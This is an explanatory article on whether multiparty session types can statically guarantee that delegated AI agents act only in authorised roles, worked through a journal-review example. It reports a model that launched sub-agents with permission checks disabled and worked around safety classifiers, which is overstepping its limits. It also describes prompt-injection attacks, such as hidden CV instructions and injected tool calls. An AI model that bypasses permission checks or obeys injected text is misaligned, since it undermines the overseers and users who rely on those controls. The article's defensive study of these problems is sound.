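# Can multiparty session types guarantee that delegated AI agents act only in the roles they were authorised to represent?

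## Delegated AI agents and what a static guarantee means

Multiparty session types are a technique from programming-language theory for checking conversations among several programs. A designer writes a protocol specifying who sends which message to whom and in what order. A checker then examines each program before it runs and rejects any that could depart from its part. The basic technique does not check whether a program has permission to act in that part. *Dynamic Role Authorization in Multiparty Conversations* (Ghilezan, Jakšić and colleagues, 2014) adds this check to conversation types, a close relative of session types. The check works even when permission arrives in a message halfway through the conversation.

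The programs in that theory are fixed texts, whereas a language model determines each next step in many of the programs that now book flights, file tickets and write code for people. The theory appeals to anyone who delegates work to such programs because it offers a proof, in advance, that no participant will act in a role that nobody gave it.

### Agents, principals and chains

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions as well as words. The model emits a tool call, a structured request that names an operation such as `send_email` and supplies its parameters. Surrounding software carries out the operation and adds the result to the model's input, and the model chooses again. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) points out that nobody fixes the sequence of calls beforehand. The sequence depends on what the model reads as it runs, and some of that comes from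 strangers through documents, web pages and tool outputs. An agent may also split a task among other agents, called sub-agents, which may split their parts again.

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, consider an agent that books a holiday. The agent may not need permission to search the web for ideas, but it does need permission to read the traveller's calendar and pay for the flight. The traveller could paste a card number into the prompt and ask the agent to keep to a budget, but the budget would then hold only as long as the model followed it. South and colleagues prefer to have the booking service store the card and enforce the limit.

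The traveller is the agent's principal, the person or organisation for whom it acts. Security researchers often use the word more broadly. *AuthorityLens* (2026) uses it for any entity, human or language model, that holds authorisations and to which others can attribute the use of those authorisations. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) uses it for an agent that passes a task to a subordinate. The narrow sense suits a question about permission better because it distinguishes the person who can grant authority from the software that uses it.

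A delegation chain runs from the principal through the agent and any sub-agents to the tools. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) sets five security goals under the assumption that an attacker may control the output of any model in the chain. Two of these goals are that each hop should only narrow the authority it passes on (attenuation) and that every privileged action should be traceable to a chain.

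At each link, a service has to establish who is making a request (authentication) and whether the requester may do what it asks (authorisation). Neither check can replace the other. South and colleagues describe a telemedicine portal to which a physician's agent logs in with ordinary credentials. The portal treats the agent as a physician with a physician's full abilities and opens every patient record to it, including a video that the agent cannot process because it handles only text. The login established whose account it was, but not what the agent could or should do there.

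### A paper to review

Ghilezan and colleagues illustrate their theory with a journal's submission system. An editor holds a confidential paper and authorises a professor to act as its reviewer. The professor passes that authorisation to a student. The editor extends the deadline, the student reports to the professor, and the editor receives a final decision from the reviewer. Nobody may read the submission without authorisation. The messages that grant authorisation are themselves part of the protocol.

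The example applies to AI agents with little change. Suppose the editor lets the professor's agent act as reviewer, and the agent hands the work to a sub-agent. Although the professor is the agent's principal, the editor decides who may read the paper. The editor's permission might cover both agents, or it might cover only the professor's agent, in which case handing over the work was itself a breach of confidence.

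Delegation also raises the question of who may send the verdict. In the original protocol, the student writes the report and the professor's program sends the verdict, although by that point both hold permission to act as reviewer. A sub-agent with access to the submission system could send its own verdict, and the editor might be unable to tell it from the one the professor's agent was going to send.

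A sub-agent may not receive the rules it is supposed to follow. In the delegation experiments of *Delegated Misalignment*, the sub-agent receives only the instruction that the first agent forwards, without the original task or the reasoning behind the handover, and that instruction may omit sensitive context. If it omits the editor's confidentiality terms, the sub-agent has no way to take them into account.

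*When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026) reviews research on assistants that deal with people other than their user. It found work on similar questions: which principal an assistant represents, whether an approval is valid for that principal, and whether the resulting act stays within the approval's scope. It found no demonstration in that literature that existing controls reliably stop an invalid authorisation from leading to a consequential act.

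### Why an instruction is not a guarantee

The easiest remedy is to write into the prompt that the agent must not show the paper to anyone, and must not send a verdict before the professor approves it. But the agent also has to read the paper, and text in the paper could lead it to break these rules.

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read. If the attack works, the agent carries out those instructions as though its user had given them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025) gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling a recruiter's model to approve it for interview. An author could hide similar instructions in work sent to an agent acting as a reviewer.

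David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into an ordinary form field. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command, whatever it contains. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, which includes both the editor's rule and the author's hidden sentence. David C therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent the attack. In June 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reported a warning from Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a software-security organisation, that prompt injection remains an "unresolved problem".

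Models have nevertheless become much harder to fool. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives results from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a firm that runs public contests in attacking AI models. The benchmark contains 1,804 attacks across 37 scenarios. Against Fable 5.1, an attacker succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with fifteen. Against most models from other developers, an attacker with fifteen attempts succeeded between 24% and 53% of the time. OpenAI likewise describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to injection than its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

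These rates are impressive, but they measure how a model fared against attacks that Gray Swan had already collected, and an attacker can write new ones.

Rules can also fail with no attacker present. While monitoring its own internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found cases in which the model launched sub-agents with permission checks disabled, apparently to finish the user's task. These cases and those in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission hooks together made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Muruaga concludes that an approval requirement that exists only in a prompt is not equivalent to one that separate software enforces.

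### Checking before the run and during it

A static check examines a program before the program runs. Here is a one-line program in Haskell, a language with an unusually informative system of types:

```haskell
factorial 5 :: Int
```

The type after the double colon classifies the result as a whole number. In Haskell, any expression that reads or deletes a file or uses the network has `IO` in its type, so an expression whose type is plain `Int` can only compute.

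Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, apply this to agents. Their system asks a language model to answer a request by writing a Haskell program, and checks the program's type before running it. Suppose someone asks an AI calculator to delete all the files on the server and then compute the factorial of 5. The model may well write that program, but its type is `IO Int` rather than the required `Int`, so the system rejects it before it runs, without having to recognise the request as malicious. The model then gets the error message and tries again.

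Type soundness makes such a check worth having. A type system is sound if a program that passes the check never reaches any of a named class of bad states, whatever its input. The usual proof first shows that a program that passes is not already in a bad state, and then that whenever such a program takes one step of execution, the program that remains would also pass. Therefore, no number of steps can lead to a bad state. Ghilezan and colleagues use this method to prove that a program that passes their check never reaches an authorisation error, in which a process is about to act in a role, or hand one on, without permission.

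Soundness rules out only the named class of behaviour. A program of type `Int` cannot delete files, but it can still get the factorial wrong. Soundness also applies to a particular language, and languages can include features that bypass the type system. Standard Haskell has a function, `unsafePerformIO`, that lets a program access files without its type showing this, so Zhou and colleagues point to a restricted dialect that omits it. They also require the code around the agent, including the logic that retries after an error, to be in the same typed language.

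A sound checker also rejects some harmless programs. Haskell rejects `if True then 5 else "five"`, even though it could only produce 5, because the checker compares the types of both branches without determining which one will run.

A tester runs the program on chosen inputs and watches what happens. This can reveal a fault, but it cannot cover the inputs nobody chose, even in a test as large as Gray Swan's 1,804 attacks. A soundness theorem for the calculator covers every request anyone could type into it, but only for effects such as deleting files.

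A runtime check examines an action when a program attempts it. In *DelegateGuard* (2026), every upload, email, memory write and new delegation must pass a monitor outside the language model. Muruaga's design also sends each request through software outside the model, which compares it with the permissions that hold at that point in the delegation chain and with what the session has already done. An agent allowed to read confidential papers and send external email can leak a paper without exceeding either permission, and only a check with access to the session's history can catch the combination.

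Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call straight after the agent's first legitimate one, so that the test of the mechanism didn't rely on the model's own resistance. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, the mechanism reduced the share of attacks that leaked data from between 75% and 100% to zero in all four domains. It also reduced utility by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in the other.

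A runtime check has the great advantage of working on programs that nobody can inspect beforehand, such as a language model choosing its next tool call. Its weakness is that it can act too late. When the monitor blocks the sub-agent's verdict, the sub-agent may already have read the paper, and the report is still unsent as the deadline passes. A static check would have rejected the arrangement before anyone opened the paper.

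### "Role" and "delegation"

Protocol theorists, security engineers and people who write prompts all talk about roles, and they mean different things.

In a protocol, a role is a part in the conversation, defined by the messages it sends and receives. For example, the reviewer is whoever receives the deadline extension and sends the final decision. Several participants may act in one role, and one participant may act in several. In access control, a role is a set of permissions. An administrator might add an account to the "reviewer" group, which allows it to open the folder of submissions. A prompt can also assign a role in the sense of a persona, for example by telling the model that it is a meticulous reviewer with thirty years' experience. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) uses the word in both the persona and access-control senses within a few paragraphs.

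A persona grants no permissions, so an agent with the right prompt could write an excellent review of a paper it was not authorised to open. Membership of the access-control group may let an account open the folder at any time, even after the decision has gone out, whereas a protocol role also fixes when each message may be sent in the conversation. Ghilezan and colleagues add permissions to protocol roles, so a participant can have a role in the protocol and still lack authorisation to perform it.

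Task delegation means that an agent hands part of its job to another agent or to a tool. The sentence "Review this paper by Friday" is itself a task delegation. Ibrahim and Li model this on contract law, where a delegator transfers to a delegate a duty owed to a third party, the obligee. In the journal's case, the obligee is the editor. But a delegate who takes on the duty to review a paper does not thereby gain the right to open the file.

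Session delegation means passing one's end of a running conversation to another process. The sub-agent would receive the agent's channel to the editor and continue the exchange from where the agent left off. Authorisation passing instead sends permission to act in a role or on a channel. In the journal protocol, the professor sends the student the channel for the submission in one message and the permission to act as reviewer in a later one. Between the two messages, the student can take part in the conversation as a student but cannot yet act as reviewer.

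Real agents easily blur these distinctions. When an agent gives its sub-agent an instruction, an open connection to the journal and its own login details, it delegates the task, the session and the authority together, and no message records which of these the editor had agreed to.

### The question in precise form

For the programs in their theory, Ghilezan and colleagues prove that if the whole system passes the type check at the start, no sequence of steps can lead it to a state that contains an authorisation error. Here, the whole system means the editor's program, the professor's agent, the sub-agent and their tools. The theory does not cover language models or the possibility that the permissions in the types might differ from the ones that people meant to give.

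For a chain of agents, the question is therefore whether a system that passes a type check against the journal's protocol can still go wrong. It goes wrong if any run, on any submitted paper, reaches a point where the agent or the sub-agent is about to read the submission or send the verdict as reviewer without permission that the editor and the professor actually gave.

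## What multiparty session types check about roles

Session types were first developed for communication between two programs. If one program sends a title and then waits for a price, its partner must wait for a title and then send a price, so the type of one end determines the type of the other. With three or more participants, checking that each pair matches is not enough to prevent deadlock. *Global Types with Internal Delegation* (Castellani, Dezani-Ciancaglini and colleagues, 2020) describes three participants in a ring, each waiting for a message from the left before sending one to the right. Each pair matches, but none of them ever sends a message because all three are waiting.

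Honda, Yoshida and Carbone (2008), in *Multiparty Asynchronous Session Types*, avoided this by starting from the whole conversation. A designer writes a global type, which specifies every message with its sender and receiver. Projection then derives a local type for each role, which describes what that role must do in the conversation. A checker compares each program separately with the local type of its role, so programmers can work independently once they have agreed on the global type.

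### One protocol, three local types

The core of the grammar is small. In the notation of Masters and Yoshida (2026), in *What Is a Good Projection?*, and leaving out parallel composition, a global type G and a local type T have these forms:

```
G ::= p → q : { m1(B1). G1, ..., mn(Bn). Gn }  |  μt. G  |  t  |  end

T ::= q ⊕ { m1(B1). T1, ..., mn(Bn). Tn }
   |  q & { m1(B1). T1, ..., mn(Bn). Tn }      |  μt. T  |  t  |  end
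```

In the first form, role p sends role q one of the messages m1 to mn. Each message carries data of some type B, and p's choice of message determines how the conversation continues. μt marks the start of a loop, and t jumps back to it. In a local type, ⊕ means the role chooses a message and sends it to q, while & means the role must be ready to receive any of the listed messages from q.

Take a simplified version of the journal's protocol. The editor (E) sends a paper to the reviewer (R), the reviewer accepts or rejects it, and the editor tells the author (A):

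```
G  =  E → R : paper(File).
      R → E : { accept(Report). E → A : accepted(Text). end,
                reject(Report). E → A : rejected(Text). end }
```

To project G onto a role, go through the messages in order. Write ⊕ where the role sends and & where it receives, and skip the messages that don't involve it. The editor and the reviewer take part in every choice, so their local types follow directly:

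```
Editor:    R ⊕ paper(File).
           R & { accept(Report). A ⊕ accepted(Text). end,
                 reject(Report). A ⊕ rejected(Text). end }

Reviewer:  E & paper(File).
           E ⊕ { accept(Report). end,
                 reject(Report). end }
```

Projecting the protocol onto the author takes more work, because the author has no part in the reviewer's choice but receives a different message depending on it. The two branches give two candidates for the author's local type, `E & accepted(Text). end` and `E & rejected(Text). end`. The author needs a single program that handles either decision, so projection has to merge the two types into one.

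Honda and colleagues allow a merge only when the candidates are identical, so under their 2008 rule this protocol has no projection onto the author. A designer could get round the rule by calling both messages `decision` and putting the outcome in the text. Hou, Yoshida and Kuhn (2024), in *Less is More Revisited*, call the strict rule plain merging and contrast it with the full merging of later systems. Under full merging, a role that may receive different messages from the same sender simply has to be ready for all of them:

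```
Author:    E & { accepted(Text). end,
                 rejected(Text). end }
```

When a message occurs in both branches, what follows it in one branch must also be compatible with what follows it in the other. *Mixed Choice in Asynchronous Multiparty Session Types* (2026) requires the two continuations to be the same, while *Top-down = Bottom-up* (2026) merges them too.

### Checking a program against its part

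The reviewer's program might look like this, where `E?` receives from the editor, `E!` sends to the editor and `0` stops:

```
E?paper(x). if sound(x) then E!accept⟨report(x)⟩. 0
                        else E!reject⟨report(x)⟩. 0
```

The check is easiest to follow backwards from the end of the program. Stopping has the type `end`. Sending `accept` and then stopping has the type `E ⊕ accept(Report). end`. The checker may widen this to a choice between `accept` and `reject`, because a role allowed to send either message can always choose the same one. It widens the other branch in the same way, so both branches have the same type. Adding the first receive in front gives exactly the reviewer's local type.

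The checker does not work out which branch will run, just as Haskell's type checker does not for an `if`. The true-or-false answer to `sound(x)` could therefore come from a statistician, a coin flip or a language model, and a reviewer's program that rejects every paper would also pass the check.

The widening step is an instance of subtyping, which lets a program send fewer of the listed messages or receive additional ones. An author's program that also handles the message `withdrawn` therefore passes the check, although the editor will never send it. A program that handles only `accepted` fails, because the editor may send `rejected`.

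In Masters and Yoshida's system, one further rule gives the whole session the type G. The rule applies only if G has a projection onto every role and the program in each role has the type that projection produces. The journal therefore gets no guarantee from checking only the editor and the author.

### Protocols that have no projection

Suppose that the author has to act on the decision before anyone has announced it:

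```
E → R : paper(File).
R → E : { accept(Report). A → E : final(File). end,
          reject(Report). A → E : withdraw(Text). end }
```

The candidates for the author are now `E ⊕ final(File). end` and `E ⊕ withdraw(Text). end`. Full merging cannot combine them because it combines only messages that a role receives. A role can safely be ready to receive either of two messages, but here the author would have to choose which one to send without having received anything that shows which is right. If the author sent a final version after a rejection, the editor's program would be waiting for `withdraw` instead.

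Stutz and D'Osualdo (2025) find the same fault in an election protocol in *An Automata-theoretic Basis for Specification and Type Checking of Multiparty Protocols*. An arbiter notifies the winner, and the loser must then concede to the winner, but nobody has told the loser the result. The journal can fix its protocol by having the editor first send the author `accepted` or `rejected`. The author's two candidate local types then begin with different messages from the same sender, so they merge.

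Other failures come from the method rather than the protocol. If the arbiter notifies the winner and the winner tells the loser, each participant can work out its part from what it receives. Stutz and D'Osualdo point out that the existing session-type systems they know of reject this protocol because the arbiter's first message goes to a different receiver in each branch. Their own projection handles it, and finds a workable set of local behaviours whenever one exists, provided that a single participant makes each choice and the options are distinct. They prove that without this restriction no algorithm can decide in general whether such a set exists.

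Hou and colleagues discuss an alternative that uses no global type and checks the set of local types directly. It can accept more programs but needs more computation, and the problem becomes undecidable when messages wait in unbounded queues. Besides documenting the protocol, a global type therefore lets the checker treat each program separately.

### What typing guarantees

Honda and colleagues state three guarantees. Communication safety means that no participant receives a message it cannot handle. Session fidelity means that the messages follow the global type, so the editor cannot announce a decision that the reviewer has not yet sent. Progress means that the programs never get stuck before they finish, which rules out deadlock, but it requires conditions that the other two guarantees do not.

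One condition is that each part of a program uses a single session at a time. Suppose the reviewer and the editor hold a second conversation about the reviewer's fee. The reviewer waits for confirmation of the fee before sending the report, and the editor waits for the report before confirming the fee. Each conversation follows its own global type, but neither can ever continue. Honda and colleagues also require that whenever a program is ready to start or join a session, the others it needs are ready too. An agent that holds several conversations at once may well break the first condition, so a proof for each protocol alone would not show that the agent finishes its work.

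A deadlock-free system can still leave a participant waiting forever. Masters and Yoshida describe two participants who exchange messages endlessly while a third waits for a message that never comes. The system counts as deadlock-free because it is always doing something. An editor who may extend the deadline without limit could keep the author waiting in this way. Liveness, a stronger property, requires that every waiting participant eventually gets to communicate.

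The proofs rest on subject reduction, the session version of the step-by-step argument for type soundness. An expression such as `factorial 5` keeps the type `Int` as it runs, but a conversation uses up its type as the messages go by. Masters and Yoshida therefore state the theorem as follows, where M is the set of running programs and an arrow is a step of execution:

```
If M has type G and M → M′,
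then M′ has some type G′ such that G →* G′.
```

The star means zero or more steps, since a program may compute something without sending a message. In the journal example, once the paper has arrived, the rest of G starts with the reviewer's reply, and the rest of each program fits its part of that. If the reviewer then sends `accept`, the remaining global type is `E → A : accepted(Text). end`, whose projection onto the author contains only `accepted`. The author's program is still ready to receive `rejected` as well.

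The extra readiness is harmless, but because of it a proof cannot require each role's type to match its projection exactly at every step. Hou and colleagues instead use a looser condition called association, which requires each role's type to be a subtype of its projection. This condition rules out error states and still holds after every step, as the soundness argument requires.

Several published proofs got this wrong. Some assumed that the types of any two roles mirror each other, which full merging does not ensure. Hou and colleagues show that in those cases the theorem was true despite the faulty proof. *Multiparty Asynchronous Session Types* (Tirore, Bengtson and Carbone, 2025), which takes its main title from the 2008 paper, gives a counterexample to the original theory's subject-reduction theorem. In that theory several roles can share a message queue. One role can therefore send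 its choice to a second role and data to a third, and the third can read the data before the second reads the choice, which the global type does not permit. Tirore and colleagues added a restriction on global types and proved the repaired theorem in Coq, a program that checks proofs. The counterexample cannot arise if each sender has a separate queue to each receiver, as in most later systems.

Masters and Yoshida then set out general conditions that a projection must meet. Eight published projections satisfy them, while four others lead to type systems in which subject reduction fails. The guarantee therefore depends on which projection a tool uses.

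Computer-checked proofs now cover much of the basic theory. Ekici, Kamegai and Yoshida (2025), in *Formalising Subject Reduction and Progress for Multiparty Session Processes*, proved in Coq that well-typed programs never get stuck if each sender waits for its receiver. Keskin, Yoshida and van Glabbeek (2026), in *Formally Verified Liveness with Multiparty Session Types in Rocq*, gave the first computer-checked proof of liveness, using Rocq, the new name for Coq. Their theorem requires a balanced global type, in which any participant who still has something to do must appear within a bounded number of steps. The editor's endless extensions break that rule. Their proof also uses plain merging, so it covers the journal's protocol with a single `decision` message, but not the version with `accepted` and `rejected`.

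### Handing over a conversation

So far each program has kept its role from start to finish. With session delegation, the role can change hands partway through. Suppose the professor's agent (P) has received the paper as reviewer and wants a sub-agent (S) to send the verdict. The two of them hold a separate session with its own global type, in which the data in the message is the rest of the reviewer's part:

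```
H  =  P → S : handover( E ⊕ { accept(Report). end,
                              reject(Report). end } ). end
```

The checker treats each session endpoint as linear, so exactly one program may hold it at any time. Under Honda and colleagues' rule for delegation, the rest of the sender's program must not use the endpoint it has given away. If the agent's program sends the `handover` message and then sends a verdict itself, it fails the check. Type checking thus prevents the agent and the sub-agent from both sending verdicts in the reviewer's name.

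Linearity does not apply to ordinary data. The paper is a file, so the agent can keep a copy after handing over the conversation, or send copies in any other session whose type allows it.

The editor's program needs no change. Honda and colleagues illustrate this with Alice, who passes Bob her capability to send a number to Carol. Carol's type is the same either way, and she need not know about the hand-over. This lets a programmer subcontract part of a job without rewriting everyone else's code. But it is a problem for an editor who has promised the author confidentiality, because the journal's global type G does not include the sub-agent.

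Under the 2008 rule, a program that already takes part in a session cannot receive a second role in it, so the author's program could not acquire the reviewer's end. However, the author could run a second program to receive it. Honda and colleagues chose this rule to keep the presentation simple. They remark that a program with two roles in one session usually deadlocks, but that a more generous rule would work equally well.

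Castellani and colleagues include the hand-over in the global type. In their example, a client asks a seller for the price of a book. If the client agrees to buy, the seller contacts a bank and lends it the seller's role while the client sends a card number. The bank then returns the role, and the seller sends a delivery date. With ordinary session delegation, this scenario needs two global types, and they don't specify whether the seller contacts the bank before or after the client agrees. If the seller contacted the bank first and the client then declined, the bank would be left waiting. Castellani and colleagues use a single global type that fixes the order, and they prove that the session always makes progress.

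The journal could use the same idea to let a sub-agent send the report while the reviewer keeps the final decision:

```
E → R : paper(File)
R → S : brief(Text)
        R lends its role to S
R → E : report(Text)        (S sends this)
        S returns the role to R
R → E : accept or reject
```

The two lines without arrows stand for special symbols in Castellani and colleagues' notation. Between them, the reviewer's own program must do nothing. An editor who reads this global type before agreeing to it can see that a sub-agent will take part, and at which point. But the editor's program cannot detect the hand-over, because the editor's local type still describes messages from R and does not mention S, just as the client's type in the bookshop mentions only the seller. The designer must also plan for the hand-over, since an agent cannot lend its role to a sub-agent that the global type does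 not include.

### Joining and leaving

Honda and colleagues fix the number of participants before a session starts. A journal may need a second reviewer after the first has fallen silent. Deniélou and Yoshida (2011), in *Dynamic Multirole Session Types*, allow for this by treating a role as a class of participants who all follow the same local type. A global type can then address everyone who currently holds the role:

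```
μt. ∀x : reviewer. { E → x : paper(File).
                     x → E : report(Text) }. t
```

On each pass through the loop, the editor's program asks a registry for the current reviewers and runs one copy of the exchange with each of them. To join, a participant gives its own name and the role it wants, and the registry adds it to the list. The `quit` command removes it. A participant that joined partway through an exchange could disrupt it, so Deniélou and Yoshida use a lock that makes late arrivals wait until the current participants have finished. They prove that late arrivals will eventually join and be able to proceed.

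Castellani and colleagues handle participants who may not be needed. Suppose the editor can decline a paper unread, leaving the reviewer with nothing to do. In the ordinary theory, the reviewer's candidate types would be "receive a paper" in one branch and `end` in the other, and these do not merge. In their system, the message that carries the paper can also connect the reviewer to the session, so a reviewer who never hears from the editor is not left waiting in it.

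With connecting messages, a participant already in the session decides whom to admit, while under Deniélou and Yoshida's rule newcomers admit themselves. A registry records who has joined and in which role, but the rule doesn't check whether a newcomer was entitled to join.

### The well-typed impostor

The original theory has no such test either. A program that joins a session as reviewer has the form `a[R](s). P`, where `a` is a shared name at which the participants meet, `s` stands for the session's channels and `P` is the rest of the program. Simplified, Honda and colleagues' typing rule for it is:

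```
a is the meeting point for G      P has the type of G projected onto R
----------------------------------------------------------------------
                    a[R](s). P  is well typed
```

Both conditions above the line are about the protocol and the program's behaviour. Neither is about who runs the program or who chose them as reviewer. Suppose a rival of the author, whom the editor has never approached, runs this:

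```
a[R](s). E?paper(x). E!reject⟨prepared_report⟩. 0
```

The rival's program receives a paper and then sends `reject` with a report, as a reviewer may, so the checker accepts it. If the rival's program and the professor's are both waiting at `a`, the rule that starts the session allows either to join. If the rival's joins, every theorem above still holds. The messages arrive in the right order, no program gets stuck, and the author receives a rejection. But the editor has sent a confidential paper to an unauthorised reader in the first message.

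The rival does need to know the name `a`. In this theory a program can keep a name private, and no other program can guess it, so knowing the name works as a permission, but a crude one, because it lets a program join in any role in the protocol. The author needs `a` to join as author, but could also use it to join as reviewer. A name is also ordinary data, so any program that has it can copy it and pass it on.

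Guarding the meeting point would not be enough, because session delegation bypasses it. The professor may have joined as reviewer with the editor's approval and then handed the conversation to the rival. The type of the `handover` message specifies what remains of the reviewer's part, and the checker verifies that the receiving program will carry it out. But the type contains nothing that the checker could compare with the editor's list of approved reviewers. To allow that comparison, the type would also have to include the permission to act as reviewer, as it does in the system of Ghilezan and colleagues.

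## Types that track permission to act in a role

Ghilezan and colleagues built their permission check on conversation types, which are looser than multiparty session types about who takes part in a conversation and which program plays which role.

### Conversations without a fixed cast

Honda and colleagues' theory allows a session to use several channels. Caires and Vieira, in *Analyzing Multiparty Interaction using Conversation Types*, put the whole conversation on one channel, and the participants tell its messages apart by their labels. A program joins when another program sends it the channel. In their example, an author sends a paper to a submission system, and an editor joins only if the system accepts the paper. The system then passes the channel to the editor and sends the file. The author also sends the editor a `copyright` message, although the author's program doesn't mention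 an editor.

Conversation types have no projection. A checker instead splits the type of the conversation into slices, one for each program, and splits a slice again when a program passes the channel on. Baltazar, Caires and colleagues, in *A Type System for Flexible Role Assignment in Multiparty Communicating Systems*, added roles to these types. One of their protocols has only two messages:

```
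Sender → Receiver : hello().   Sender → Receiver : bye()
```

The obvious implementation has one program that sends both messages and another that receives them. But the checker also accepts two programs that swap roles halfway:

```
program 1:   !Sender hello().     ?Receiver bye()
program 2:   ?Receiver hello().   !Sender bye()
```

Here `!` means that a program sends in the given role, and `?` means that it receives in that role. In a larger example, a buyer passes the channel to a mailbox. The mailbox receives the delivery details as Buyer while the buyer's own program waits for the price, also as Buyer. The shop acts as both Seller and Shipper.

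Baltazar and colleagues prove that a well-typed system follows its protocol, including the role used for each message. However, the role is only a label that a programmer attaches to each action, and nothing checks whether the program is allowed to use it. Baltazar and colleagues leave security to other methods and the passing of roles to future work. The 2014 paper starts from these gaps.

### Marking every action

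Ghilezan and colleagues mark each role label to show whether the program has permission to perform the action in that role or still lacks it. They use two kinds of bracket, which are replaced here with plus and minus signs for readability. For example, `subm[reviewer-]!final()` means "send `final` on the channel `subm` as reviewer, without permission so far". The minus isn't yet an error, because the program may receive permission before it reaches that line.

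This is the journal's protocol from their paper:

```
editor    → professor : auth1(reviewer).
professor → student   : auth2(reviewer).
editor    → reviewer  : extend().
student   → professor : report().
reviewer  → editor    : final().  end
```

The messages `auth1` and `auth2` carry a role, where an ordinary message might carry a channel. Three programs implement the protocol:

```
Editor      (new subm)
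            journal[editor+]!paper(subm).
            subm[editor+]!auth1(reviewer+).
            subm[editor+]!extend().
            subm[editor+]?final(). 0

Professor   journal[professor+]?paper(a).
            a[professor+]?auth1(reviewer).
            assist[professor+]!read(a).
            a[professor+]!auth2(reviewer-).
            a[professor+]?report().
            a[reviewer-]!final(). 0

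Student     assist[student+]?read(b).
            b[student+]?auth2(reviewer).
            b[reviewer-]?extend().
            b[student+]!report(). 0
```

The editor creates a fresh channel, `subm`, and sends it to the professor, who passes it to the student. The placeholders `a` and `b` both come to stand for `subm`. The professor's program starts with two minus marks, which mean that it cannot yet act as reviewer or give anyone else permission to do so.

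An authorisation message changes the marks. Simplified, the rule is:

```
a[s+]!l(q+). P   |   a[r+]?l(q). Q
        →    P   |   Q, with every q- on channel a changed to q+
```

Both programs need permission for the roles in which they exchange the message, and the sender also needs permission for the role `q` that it gives away. The receiving program must specify that same role. The new permission applies only to the channel on which it arrived, and only in the rest of the receiving program. The student must therefore already be able to act as a student on `subm` before anyone can make them a reviewer there.

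In this notation, a system has an authorisation error when some program's next action contains a minus mark. In the theory, that program is stuck, because messages pass only between actions with plus marks. A real submission server, however, will usually process any well-formed request from a logged-in account. The type check matters because no program in a system that passes it ever reaches an action with a minus mark, so an implementation could leave the marks out without changing what the programs do.

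### Working out what is missing

The checker derives judgements of the form Δ; Γ ⊢Σ P. Δ contains the protocols for private channels such as `subm`, where each message has exactly one possible sender and receiver at any moment. Γ contains the types of shared channels, on which several programs may compete for a message. Σ, the new part, is a set of pairs, each a channel and a role, for which the program P still lacks permission. A program is well typed if the checker can derive the judgement with an empty Σ for some Δ and Γ.

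The two rules specific to this system deal with messages that carry a role. Leaving out the protocol, they are:

```
          P lacks Σ ∪ {(a, s)}
   ---------------------------------        receiving a role
      a[r+]?l(s). P   lacks Σ

               P lacks Σ
   ---------------------------------        sending a role
      a[r+]!l(s+). P  lacks Σ
      a[r+]!l(s-). P  lacks Σ ∪ {(a, s)}
```

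When a program receives permission for `s` on channel `a`, the checker removes the pair (a, s) from the list. When the program sends a role it does not yet hold, the checker adds the pair. In both cases, the checker also adds (a, r) if the program lacks permission for `r`, the role in which it acts. For ordinary sends and receives on private channels, the checker also adds a pair when their role has a minus mark. On shared channels such as `journal`, a minus mark fails the check outright.

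As with the reviewer's program in the basic theory, the check is easiest to follow from the bottom up. The right-hand column gives what the professor's program lacks from each line onwards:

```
journal[professor+]?paper(a).         nothing
a[professor+]?auth1(reviewer).        nothing
assist[professor+]!read(a).           (a, reviewer)
a[professor+]!auth2(reviewer-).       (a, reviewer)
a[professor+]?report().               (a, reviewer)
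a[reviewer-]!final().                 (a, reviewer)
0                                     nothing
```

The verdict puts the pair on the list. It stays there through the report and the grant to the student, which needs the same permission, until `auth1` removes it. For the student's program, the list grows at the deadline extension and `auth2` clears it:

```
assist[student+]?read(b).             nothing
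b[student+]?auth2(reviewer).          nothing
b[reviewer-]?extend().                (b, reviewer)
b[student+]!report().                 nothing
0                                     nothing
```

Every mark in the editor's program is a plus, so nothing is missing from that program. For programs that run side by side, the checker takes the union of their lists of what is missing, which here is empty. It also requires that nothing be missing on the new channel `subm` and that every message sent on it have a receiver.

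At the same time, the checker splits the protocol among the programs:

```
editor      !editor auth1(reviewer).  !editor extend().
            ?editor final()

professor   ?professor auth1(reviewer).  !professor auth2(reviewer).
            ?professor report().  !reviewer final()

student     ?student auth2(reviewer).  ?reviewer extend().
            !student report()
```

Different programs now handle the reviewer's two messages. The student receives `extend` as reviewer, and the professor sends `final` as reviewer. Once `auth2` has arrived, Σ would also allow the student to send a verdict, so the permission alone would not prevent two verdicts. But `final` is not in the student's slice, so a student's program that sent it would fail the protocol half of the check.

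These rules let anyone who holds a permission pass it on, but only where the protocol includes a message for doing so. An editor who wants the professor to do the work personally can leave `auth2` out of the protocol. The professor's program then fails the check if it tries to send that message.

### Right messages, wrong program

A system can follow its protocol and still end in an authorisation error. Ghilezan and colleagues show this with a small process they call Q. With names from the journal in place of their letters, it looks like this:

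```
(new subm)(  subm[editor+]!auth(reviewer+).
             office[editor+]!invite(subm).
             subm[editor+]!extend(). 0
          |  subm[professor+]?auth(reviewer). 0  )
|
office[reviewer+]?invite(c).
c[reviewer-]?extend(). 0
```

The protocol for `subm` has two messages. The editor gives the professor permission to act as reviewer, and then sends a reviewer the extension. Q follows that order. The editor authorises the professor, whose program stops. The editor then sends the channel to a third program, leaving this:

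```
subm[editor+]!extend(). 0   |   subm[reviewer-]?extend(). 0
```

The protocol requires a reviewer to receive the extension. The third program is about to receive it in that role, but the permission went to the professor. The third program has permission to act as reviewer on `office`, but that doesn't apply to `subm`.

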